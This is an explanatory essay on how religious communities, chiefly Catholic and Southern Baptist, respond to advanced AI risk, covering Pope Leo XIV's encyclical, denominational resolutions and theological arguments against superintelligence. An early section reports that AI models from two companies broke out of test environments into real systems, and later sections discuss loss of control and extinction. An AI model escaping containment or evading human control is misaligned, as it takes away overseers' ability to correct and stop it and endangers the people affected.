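# How religious communities respond to the risks of advanced AI, and whether their objections lead to action

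## What counts as a religious response to AI risk

Churches, religious authorities and ordinary believers respond to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) through what they teach about it, what they ask of governments and companies, and whether they use it themselves. Their responses differ widely, partly because they object to different things. One believer may object to a chatbot that offers to hear confession, another to software that keeps a lonely teenager company, and another to the attempt to build a machine more capable than any human being. Someone may hold one of these views without holding the others, and may not act on it.

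### The terms, and the warnings of 2026

Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people across many kinds of intellectual work, or that companies are building to do so. The term includes the chatbots of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and their "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) uses a slightly weaker definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Hardin writes for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological dangers. Under either definition, people could not out-think such an AI, which is why so much of the worry is about control.

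An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A world in which people lived comfortably while machines made every important decision would count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died.

AI researchers had discussed such outcomes for years before most of the public took notice. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the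 US government to support tools for slowing development.

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

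Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference largely to timing. American opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so the audience was already hostile to the industry. Once a belief spreads fast enough, people also adopt it because others have. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against him.

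Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would suit them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this charge but calls it reckless to dismiss the insiders, who have seen models that the public has not. The charge is hard to make against Coxon, who told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026).

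The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A secular group would therefore be about as worried as a congregation, so a congregation's worry is weak evidence of a specifically religious response.

### Who speaks, and whom their words bind

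A pope and a Baptist convention may use nearly the same words about human dignity but place very different demands on churchgoers.

An encyclical is a letter from a pope to the whole Catholic Church, and among the most authoritative forms of ordinary papal teaching. Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, in May 2026. Popes do not normally use encyclicals for infallible pronouncements, as Adibuah (2026) explains in *What is a papal encyclical?* Even so, canon 752 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* requires Catholics to give such teaching a "religious submission of the intellect and will", which is a grade below the assent of faith, and to take care to avoid what conflicts with it. Canon 753 gives bishops, singly or in national conferences, a similar authority over the Catholics in their care, though without infallibility. Leo also addressed his letter to other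 Christians and to all people of goodwill. Canon 752 does not bind them, and Ascension Press' *A Complete Guide to Pope Leo's First Encyclical* treats the letter as an invitation to Christians outside the Catholic Church.

*Donum Veritatis* (1990), from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, separates teaching on faith and morals from interventions "in the prudential order", meaning judgments about how to apply principles to particular circumstances. It concedes that some documents of the prudential kind might have deficiencies, in a passage that Aleteia's *What should we do if we disagree with a Church document* (2024) reproduces. The claim that human beings have a dignity no machine shares belongs to faith and morals, while the claim that a government ought to slow AI down by passing a particular bill this year looks much more like a prudential judgment. A Catholic could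 fully assent to the claim about dignity and still dispute the bill. Canon 752 also does not require parishioners to take political action, such as writing to a senator.

Churches in the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, send delegates to a yearly meeting that votes on resolutions. The convention's *Resolutions* page defines a resolution as "an expression of opinion or concern", whereas a motion calls for action. The convention does not use resolutions to direct its own agencies to do anything specific. It has even less control over congregations. Its *Resolution On The Autonomy Of Baptist Churches* describes the local church as free from "any power of coercion" by a general Baptist body. In The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), a former head of the convention's ethics commission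 grants that resolutions bind nobody's conscience but considers them a serious indicator of Southern Baptist consensus.

Southern Baptist churches face no penalty for ignoring a resolution on technology, but their convention has stronger ways to enforce its positions. At its June 2026 meeting, the messengers (delegates from member churches) took a first step towards a constitutional amendment to bar churches that have women pastors (Religion News Service, 2026). If the amendment takes effect, a church that defies it could lose its place in the convention.

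A fatwa is a Muslim jurist's opinion on a point of religious law, usually given in answer to a question. No single office issues fatwas for all Muslims. A Sunni Muslim who receives one may generally consult another jurist, and the opinion is legally binding only where a state makes it so. Many Shia Muslims, however, choose one senior jurist and treat his rulings as binding on themselves. A rabbinic ban likewise applies in the communities that recognise the rabbis who issued it.

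Individual clergy who take a position on AI speak only for themselves. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence, as did Paolo Benanti, who has advised the papacy on AI. Benanti's signature does not make the statement papal teaching, and no evangelical church has to follow Moore or Kim. The ministers and Christian scientists in *AI takeover*, an article in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now about the extinction warnings of September 2026, also spoke for themselves.

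However, a religion's formal authority is a poor predictor of whether its members obey. Paul VI restated the Catholic prohibition of artificial contraception in a 1968 encyclical, but most American Catholics have long disregarded it. The Amish have no pope or national convention, yet their communities still restrict cars and electricity. Fenton and Shannahan (2025), in *Critical Review of Literature Report*, cite an account that describes this prohibition as central to Amish practice and rooted in a "theology of technology". A plausible reason for the difference is that an Amish family's neighbours belong to its church and would notice a car in the yard.

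### Four steps from words to action

A religious community can speak against AI without taking any action. Four steps lead from words to action, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Step | What would show that a community has reached it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A dated text from a person or body with the standing to speak for the community | One cleric's remark to a journalist |
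| Teaching passed on to members | Sermons, courses and school materials, and members who can explain what their tradition teaches about AI | A web page of resources that members may never have opened |
| Advocacy towards governments and companies | Testimony, lobbying, letters or shareholder proposals that name a bill, an official or a firm | A general appeal to "world leaders" |
| Costly action | Members or institutions that give something up: a useful tool, a job, an investment, time at a protest | Worry that members express to a pollster |

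Public statements are easy to document. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* calls the resolution probably the first on AI ethics from a major denominational body.

Most evidence about religious teaching concerns what leaders provide, and very little concerns what members learn. For example, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops has a *Magnifica Humanitas* page that gathers resources to help the faithful understand the encyclical. The page is evidence of an effort to teach, but showing that anyone learned would require a survey of parishioners, or at least a count of the parishes that ran a course.

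Advocacy is easiest to recognise when a demand is directed at a particular person or institution. Evangelicals Now reports that in Britain, 70 MPs and peers from several parties have asked the Prime Minister to adopt an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. A church that endorsed that bill by name and sent someone to argue for it would go well beyond one that prayed for those in power to be wise.

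Practical resistance means action against AI that requires sacrifice. It includes advocacy when the lobbying uses up real money, staff time or political goodwill. Coxon, who gave up his salary and the equity he was about to receive, is a clear secular example of sacrifice. The Amish refusal of cars is a religious one, and the whole community makes that sacrifice every day.

Communities can take the steps out of order. Members may refuse a technology before any leader has written about it, and a bishops' conference may lobby on a matter that its parishes have never discussed. It can also be hard to tell whether a refusal is religiously motivated. A Baptist illustrator who refuses to use image generators may be protecting her income. Before attributing her refusal to religion, one would want her own account of her reasons or, better, evidence that believers refuse more often than otherwise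 similar nonbelievers.

### Three targets of objection

Religious objections to AI have three main targets: its use in worship, the harm that present products do, and the building of superintelligence.

Objections to AI in worship concern things that only a person or a gathered congregation can do. In 2024 the organisation Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a chatbot in the form of a priest. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025) recounts that the chatbot began to claim it could hear confession and grant absolution. After a swift backlash, the organisation's president announced within 48 hours that it would keep the chatbot but make the character a layman called Justin.

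Southern Baptists took a similar position in June 2026. One text in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) welcomes digital tools as aids to ministry, but not as replacements for pastors or the gathered church, and rules out virtual baptism and a virtual Lord's Supper. The text does not mention AI by name. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026) confirms that the messengers adopted a resolution on gathered worship. Churches can act on objections of this sort comparatively easily, since they already decide what happens in their own services.

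Harm from present products includes false or bigoted content and companion chatbots that take the place of friends. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* cites a finding that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, responded to a prompt about Muslims with violent text 66 percent of the time. It also mentions families that broke down after a relative turned to a chatbot for spiritual enlightenment. People who raise these complaints want better products, age limits or liability rules, and they need not believe that machines will one day surpass people. Their complaints may also be closer to what most Americans fear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

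An objection to building superintelligence is about something that does not exist yet. The best-known text is the Future of Life Institute's statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025. More than 50,000 people had signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would not cover ordinary AI tools.

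Moore's position shows that a person can oppose one kind of AI and support another. In the comment that Hardin published with the statement, he wants powerful AI tools developed rapidly to cure diseases and solve practical problems. He opposes "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", which he considers immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. A pastor who shares this view could use a chatbot to tidy up the parish newsletter and still call for a ban on such machines without contradicting himself.

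Whether believers use chatbots is therefore a reasonable test of an objection to chatbots, but not of one to superintelligence. Better evidence of the latter would be voting, lobbying or protesting for a prohibition, and perhaps refusing to work for AI companies or invest in them. The pastor's subscription still pays a firm that may be trying to build what he wants banned, which gives him reason to feel uncomfortable and possibly to choose another supplier. But he is asking for a law that would bind every developer, and cancelling one subscription would hardly slow any of them down.

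## The Catholic case for slowing and limiting AI

The Vatican has set out its teaching on AI mainly in two documents. *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"), a doctrinal note of January 2025, is mostly about how machine intelligence differs from human intelligence. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, published sixteen months later, Pope Leo XIV calls for slower development and objects to a few people deciding what AI systems should value.

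### What a machine lacks

Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued *Antiqua et Nova* with the approval of Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor. *Antiqua et Nova* starts from two computer scientists' definitions of intelligence, both based only on what a machine does. John McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human did the same. Alan Turing proposed a similar test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its answers from a person's.

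The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence is more than performance and belongs to the whole person, body and soul. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth. People also learn through their bodies and through one another, and they can want the truth for its own sake. A computer can reproduce the results of reasoning without any of this, so the note calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

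Catholics who want to limit AI are partly worried about people who would do badly if human worth were judged by performance. If intelligence means completing tasks, and intelligence gives people their worth, then an unconscious patient is worth less than a good program. Catholic doctrine instead bases human worth on the teaching that humans, unlike other creatures or machines, are made in the image of God, which they do not lose by falling ill.

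Leo returns to what AI is and what it lacks in paragraphs 98 and 99 of his encyclical. The Catholic position on this point concerns the machine's inner life rather than its output, so it would stand even if an AI system could prove theorems that no mathematician can.

For the same reason, an AI system could be dangerous even if the claim is true. A chess program beats grandmasters without knowing what a game is, and a machine without a soul might out-plan the people trying to switch it off. The case for slowing AI down therefore needs other premises, which Leo supplies in the encyclical.

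### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV took his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who wrote the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, when factories were remaking Europe. Leo XIII defended a living wage and workers' right to form associations, and he founded modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of doctrine on work, justice, property and the common good. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the new letter is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The choice of date likens AI to the factory, as a change in who holds power over whom.

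Leo had spoken about AI before the encyclical. In December 2025 he asked a conference at the Vatican what it means to be human at this moment in history. According to Inside the Vatican's *Letter #100, 2025, Friday, December 5* (2025), he expressed concern about AI's effect on people's "capacity for wonder and contemplation". USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) also describes nearly a decade of "Minerva Dialogues" between church leaders and executives from firms including Google and LinkedIn. Leo presented the encyclical himself on 25 May, a task that popes usually leave to cardinals, and the speakers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

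The letter runs to about 42,300 words in five chapters. Leo frames it with two building projects from the Bible. In the book of Genesis, people who share one language build a city with a tower to reach heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language, and they scatter. The second project comes from the book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court who gets the king's permission to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Families and guilds each repair a stretch, often opposite their own houses, and they finish in 52 days. Partway through, Nehemiah makes rich lenders give back the fields and houses they have taken from their poorer neighbours.

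Leo contrasts remote and prideful power with a community that builds for its own members. Both groups build something ambitious, so the contrast is not between using technology and doing without it. Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* quotes him as denying that technology is "inherently evil" or "a force antagonistic to humanity". Applied to AI, the two stories raise the questions of who decides what to build, who does the work and who benefits.

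The comparison with Nehemiah's wall works better for disputes about power than for disputes about safety. Nehemiah's neighbours understood what they were building, and a badly built wall would fall down, whereas AI developers do not fully understand how their systems work. Sharing decisions more widely would make the project fairer but would not by itself make the systems controllable.

### Why Leo wants a slower pace

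In paragraph 104 Leo rejects the idea that AI is morally neutral, like a knife that can slice bread or stab someone, so that only the user deserves blame. He holds that technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate, and use it", words that the Sisters of Mercy also quote. *Antiqua et Nova* lists almost the same groups: developers, owners, users and regulators.

A companion chatbot illustrates Leo's point. A company that earns more when people stay online longer has a reason to train its chatbot to keep lonely users talking, so the chatbot may do harm even if every user means well. *The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'* (Welch, 2026) reports that Leo returned to the point in June, when he urged developers to take responsibility.

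If he is right, lawmakers should not leave development alone and only punish misuse afterwards. Choices about funding, training and release are already moral ones, so people outside the company can reasonably ask to examine them before the product goes on sale.

That leads to paragraph 106's call for a slower pace. Leo quoted from the paragraph in a speech to Catholic legislators on 21 August (Vatican, 2026). He asked for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users, and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility".

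Legislation and regulation take time. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, while AI companies release new models every few months. Slower AI development would give legislators and regulators time to catch up. Someone with no opinion about superintelligence could accept this argument, as could someone who likes AI and wants courts and regulators to understand it.

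There are two obvious objections to slowing AI development. It may delay useful things, such as medicines, and a company or country that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Leo speaks against an AI arms race, but an appeal to everyone gives no particular company a reason to slow down first. The second objection therefore seems like a good excuse for not slowing down to companies that copy their competitors, and only an agreement that also binds their rivals would remove it.

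In the August speech, Leo also warned that rapid AI development could leave poorer nations increasingly dependent on wealthier ones, according to the National Catholic Reporter. A slowdown alone would not fix this. If the leading companies kept extending their lead, only more slowly, poorer countries would still be buying from them.

### Alignment to whose values?

In paragraph 107 Leo argues that alignment is not enough if only a few people decide what AI systems should be aligned with.

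Even if a company solved the technical problem and its AI did exactly what the company wanted, the result would still be a failure by Leo's standard. The company's managers would control the system, and everyone else would have to live with their choices about politics, sex, work and religion. In August Leo told the legislators that law and independent oversight help ensure that "no single ideology or interest dictates the values" in AI systems.

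Many secular critics of the AI companies would agree with this argument, but it addresses only one half of the alignment problem, the choice of values. The other half is technical, because people might agree on a set of values and still not know how to make a powerful system act on them. Hubinger's complaint in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was about this technical half, so a more democratic choice of values would not have resolved it. Independent oversight could help with both halves if the overseers had the skill to test the systems and the authority to stop them.

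### What "disarming" AI means

The best-known word in the encyclical is "disarm", which Leo applies to AI in paragraph 110. Explaining the word when he presented the letter, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI must be freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He added that, like nuclear energy, AI must serve everyone.

Leo's nuclear comparison shows that he does not mean AI should be abolished. A government could give up autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but keep software for reading X-rays, just as a country can give up nuclear bombs but keep nuclear power stations. He told the legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely".

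Leo is especially severe about AI in warfare. He writes that weapons that need less human control make it easier to start a war. He also calls just war theory, the traditional Catholic tests for when a war is permissible, "outdated", arguing that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. Francis had already called for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and *Antiqua et Nova* repeats his call.

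Other parts are harder to put into practice. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and so tell reactor fuel from bomb material. But the same general-purpose AI system that helps a bank find flaws in its software can help a thief find them. Disarming such a system would mean restricting who may use it and for what, and might also mean not building the most capable versions. Leo explains the word but leaves that choice to others.

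### Transhumanism

In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo criticises transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and perhaps death. Some transhumanists hope to merge with machines or copy their minds into computers.

The Catholic objection predates the present AI boom. In 2004 the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican's doctrine office, published *Communion and Stewardship*. *Communion and Stewardship* rejected as unthinkable any attempt to produce a superhuman being with new spiritual faculties by genetic modification, because people do not make souls. Catholics also hope for life after death through a bodily resurrection given by God, so a copied mind would not fulfil that hope even if the copying worked.

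Transhumanists can reply that medicine has been pushing back natural limits for centuries. Vaccines give people an immunity they were not born with, and the Church does not object to vaccination as such. It is hard to say where healing stops and enhancement begins. A Catholic may accept this and still think that some projects, such as trying to replace the human species with something better, clearly go beyond healing.

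Some people want to build superintelligence quickly because, if it would soon cure death, millions of people would die preventable deaths in each year of delay. Someone who shares Leo's view of death will feel less urgency, though he may still want a cure for cancer as soon as possible.

In paragraph 213 of the letter, Leo quotes Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*: "It is not our part to master all the tides of the world". John Grosso, writing for the Catholic site Where Peter Is, took the quotation as a criticism of Peter Thiel, an investor who admires Tolkien and has transhumanist sympathies. The line can also be read as a summary of the Catholic case for limiting AI, that people should do the good within their reach and leave some kinds of mastery alone.

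### Loss of control and extinction

Leo has said more than once what alarmed him. In St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be ‘disarmed’ for humanity’s sake* (2026), he recalls "very troubling voices" in his conversations with industry leaders, who warned him of autonomous weapons that humans cannot effectively govern. In his July message to the United Nations' AI for Good summit, reported in Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026), he also cited accounts of how people might misuse algorithms and "the loss of human agency in critical areas" as reasons for writing.

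These phrases cover more than AI researchers usually mean by loss of control. When Coxon and Hubinger warn of extinction, they mean a system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can stop. A hospital that lets software decide who gets a bed has also lost human agency in a critical area, but it could reverse this tomorrow by changing its rules. Autonomous weapons might fit either description. Leo's phrases don't indicate how likely he thinks the worse situation is.

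*Antiqua et Nova* addresses researchers' fears about advanced AI directly but briefly. It mentions artificial general intelligence, a single system that could do any intellectual task a human can, and notes that some people expect it to lead to superintelligence, but it treats both as hypothetical. It uses the words "existential risk" in its discussion of weapons, where it says some AI researchers fear that machines able to kill on their own could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It adds that this danger demands serious attention.

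The document also warns against idolatry, the worship of something other than God. AI may tempt people more than the idols of the Bible did, because it can talk back, or seem to. But people made AI, so in worshipping it they would be worshipping themselves. Even a weak chatbot could pose this danger if it flattered its users.

Leo's arguments about neutrality, pace, alignment and disarmament do not depend on superintelligence being possible, so they are useful to a wide audience, including Catholics who think the extinction warnings are nonsense. A Catholic can also agree with all four and still have no view on whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence. An appeal from a Vatican workshop in September 2025 addressed superintelligence more directly, but it was not papal teaching.

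### Too mild, or a missed opportunity?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the encyclical came from Catholics who wanted more from it. Matthew Walther, a Catholic writer and critic of AI, called it "disappointingly measured and cautious" in the New York Times the day after its release. In the religious journal First Things, Ned Desmond called it a "missed opportunity" and its comparison with Nehemiah a "blind spot". Luma Simms, in the magazine Providence, objected that Leo never refers to *Humanae Vitae*, the 1968 encyclical on contraception. The omission matters because Paul VI argued in *Humanae Vitae* that there are limits to the power people may exercise over their own bodies, which is a natural premise for an attack on transhumanism.

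The theologian Thomas Massaro used one of Walther's words as praise, writing in *A.I. and the human person* (2026) that Leo "draws measured judgments" about the promises and risks of AI. Sally Scholz, in the National Catholic Reporter, admired the letter's emphasis on solidarity and wrote that it "beautifully synthesizes the tradition". David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, welcomed the letter because he found that it closely echoes established principles of international law, as he wrote in *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

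Walther and Massaro seem to agree that the letter's tone is measured but disagree about whether the situation calls for that. A measured letter is appropriate if AI has both benefits and harms and needs better rules, but it is far too mild if AI is inherently bad for people or if its makers may lose control of it within a few years.

Leo could have made a specific demand about a particular class of AI system, though Catholics would have disagreed more openly. Francis asked for a ban on a particular class of weapons, and nobody thought he had exceeded his office. Leo's defenders could add that a specific demand, such as a two-year halt to training large models, would be a prudential judgment and so bind Catholics less firmly, but this does not fully excuse vagueness.

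The wider public saw the letter as more radical than Walther did. Jokes spread online about the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Other commenters ran the text through Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI-written prose, and reported that it flagged several paragraphs. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic doubted that the tool was reliable and pointed to a report that Leo had written the letter with pen and paper.

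### Legal personhood for AI

On 30 October 2026 Leo told a group of AI scientists that an AI system should never have rights or count as a person in law. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, his reason was that legal personhood for machines risks obscuring human responsibility. AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), a Japanese report whose headline includes "machines are not human", adds that he wants an AI agent's developers to answer clearly for what it does.

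A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, which includes companies as well as human beings. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. By 2020 it opposed the idea.

An example illustrates Leo's worry. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records. Today the customer can sue the business that deployed the agent, or perhaps its developer. If the agent were a legal person, the business could argue that the customer should sue the agent, which may own nothing. Supporters of personhood answer that the law could require the agent to carry insurance. That would compensate the customer, but it would leave the developer with less reason to be careful. Developers who must pay for harm their agents cause have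 a reason to test them longer, so Leo's position on liability also supports his call for a slower pace.

Leo's argument about responsibility can persuade people who reject his theology, but his opposition to AI rights depends more on that theology. Some philosophers think that AI systems may eventually be able to suffer, and that those systems would have a claim to protection even if this was inconvenient for the courts. Leo can dismiss the possibility because Catholic teaching holds that a machine has no inner life to protect. Someone less sure of that would need another reason to refuse AI systems rights, and might accept protecting them from cruelty while keeping their makers liable, much as the law does with animals and their owners.

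In the same speech Leo said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the institutions to apply them, especially international ones, are missing. This is the closest he comes to answering the company that fears its rivals, since only an international body could hold every company to the same pace.

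### What the Vatican set up

The Vatican's own new institution is much more modest. At the start of May 2026, Leo approved a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies: the departments for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. The decision became public on 16 May, the day after he signed the encyclical. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the members take turns coordinating the work.

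The commission's job is to help these bodies share information about their AI projects and to discuss policies for using AI inside the Holy See, the Church's central government. Its mandate gives it no power over AI companies or over Catholic dioceses, universities or hospitals, so even an active commission would mainly affect how the Vatican itself behaves. Vatican City, the state that the pope rules, had already adopted AI guidelines, which took effect in January 2025.

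Other parts of the Vatican are working to spread the teaching. The Sisters of Mercy report that the department for human development, one of the commission's seven members, has issued a pastoral proposal to accompany the encyclical. Leo has continued to address the subject in his remarks in June, his message to the summit in July, and his speeches to legislators in August and to scientists in October.

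Of these audiences, legislators have the most direct power to do what Leo asks. He gave them aims such as privacy, transparency and protection from exploitation, and left them to write the bills. National bishops' conferences are responsible for lobbying for particular bills, and the US bishops have begun to lobby on AI.

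## The religious case against building superintelligence

Leo asks governments and companies to slow AI down. Some Christian leaders instead ask companies to keep building useful AI, such as software that reads scans or finds new drugs. They ask that nobody build a machine beyond human control that could out-think everyone and act on its own.

A believer might argue as follows. God put human beings in charge of the earth on his behalf, and they answer to him for what they do with it. Making tools is part of that work, because a tool leaves its user in charge, and making one that cures a disease is a way of loving one's neighbour. A machine that is smarter than everyone and that nobody can switch off would leave no one in charge. Its builders would be giving away authority that God had only lent them, and they would be giving away everyone else's too, probably for good. If ordinary tools can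 deliver most of the benefits, there is no excuse for taking that risk.

This argument also depends on facts that scripture does not supply, chiefly that people could not control such a machine. Jones (2025), who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religious groups, says in *God, Humanity and AI* that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable "by nature". The institute's Statement on Superintelligence assumes less, because its signers would lift the prohibition they call for once there was both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

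Christians who oppose superintelligence usually appeal to idolatry, stewardship, the image of God or the limits proper to creatures. One way to test each premise is to ask whether someone who accepts it would still object to a superintelligence that met both of the Statement's conditions.

### Idolatry

Some enthusiasts for superintelligence invite the charge of idolatry. Jones mentions Anthony Levandowski, who founded a "church of AI", and Bryan Johnson, who has said, "We will create God in our own image." In the British magazine Premier Christianity, Chris Goswami describes a more ordinary case, a young Christian who asks AI for advice every day because "God doesn't answer – but AI does".

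Her chatbot is not superintelligent, which shows why idolatry is a weak reason for banning superintelligence in particular. The sin lies in how people regard a machine, regardless of how capable it is. Churches can respond by preaching against it.

A superintelligence might tempt many more people to idolatry, because it would give better answers. Proof that it was safe would not reduce the temptation and might increase it, so someone who opposes superintelligence as an idol should want a permanent ban, not one that ends when scientists are satisfied that it is safe. If the idolatry lies instead in the builders' wish to make a god, the objection does not apply to a company that builds the same machine only to make money, though Christians have objections to that motive too.

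### Stewardship

In Genesis 1, God gives humans dominion over the earth and tells them to fill and subdue it. Many Christians read this as stewardship. A steward manages an estate for its owner. He may hire workers and buy machinery, but he may not sign the estate over to someone else.

American evangelicals applied the idea to AI in a 2019 statement of principles from the Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC). ERLC's guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*, includes the full text. In Article 1 the signers deny that technology should ever "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone. In Article 11 they say that AI should never receive governing authority, "even in a highly advanced state".

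Stewardship supports the proposed prohibition better than the other premises do, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would take over the world entrusted to humans whether or not anyone worshipped it. The objection also weakens at about the point where the Statement would lift its prohibition, since people who could control the machine would remain stewards. Stewardship would still require them not to hand it their decisions voluntarily, as does Article 11.

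Other Christians draw the opposite conclusion from the same verse. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* describes AI as "a divine gift given in service of our work to fill and subdue". On this reading, a Christian who refuses a powerful tool resembles the servant in Jesus's parable who buries his master's money instead of investing it. Opponents of superintelligence can reply that a machine nobody controls does not serve anyone's work. The reply is sound, but under it developers could still build right up to the point where control fails, and they may not know where that point is until they have passed it.

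### The image of God

The doctrine of the image of God gives people who fear that a machine better than them at everything would make them worthless a reason not to. If human worth does not depend on ability, a more able machine cannot reduce it. The evangelicals of 2019 accepted this consequence in Article 12, expecting AI that "will far surpass many human abilities" but denying that it "will make us more or less human". By itself, the doctrine supports rules against treating people as less than human, but not a ban on capable machines.

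The doctrine that humans bear God's image supports a stronger objection if superintelligence might kill people. In Genesis 9:6 murder is an offence against God because the victim bears his image, and messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention cited the verse in June 2026 when they condemned political violence. Risking every human life would be a far larger offence of the same kind. But secular people also think it is wrong to risk killing everyone, and most of them reach that conclusion without the doctrine.

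The doctrine that God made humans in his image matters most in an argument with people who would accept human extinction if something better followed. Jones reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton is open to a "successor species" replacing humans. Someone who values intelligence or happiness wherever it occurs may struggle to say what would be wrong with a cleverer, happier successor. A believer can answer that God made humans in his image, but not the successor. Jones asks why anyone who rejects the image of God would "prioritise humans at all". He goes too far, because plenty of atheists want their grandchildren to live. Still, the doctrine rules out replacing humanity with anything, however good, even if scientists agreed and the public supported it.

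### The limits proper to creatures

Many Christians also believe that God set limits that his creatures should accept gladly. They usually cite the tower of Babel, which Leo reads as a story about remote and prideful power. Evangelical writers tend to stress overreach, and they applied the story to AI before ChatGPT existed, as in Christianity Today's *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today’s Tower of Babel* (2020). Sears, a Christian technologist, told The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, that the ambition to replicate humanity "echoes the hubris of the Babel builders".

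It is hard to say where the limit lies. Few Christians object to aeroplanes or hospital scanners, though God did not give people wings or X-ray vision. Sears himself calls AI a new tool from God. Anyone who places the limit at superintelligence needs a reason, and the most convincing one is loss of control, which is the same as the stewardship argument.

Babel is also an awkward story for supporters of the Statement. The builders spoke one language and agreed on the plan, so the tower had full public support, but God stopped them anyway. If superintelligence is wrong in the way the tower was, public support and scientific consensus will not make it right.

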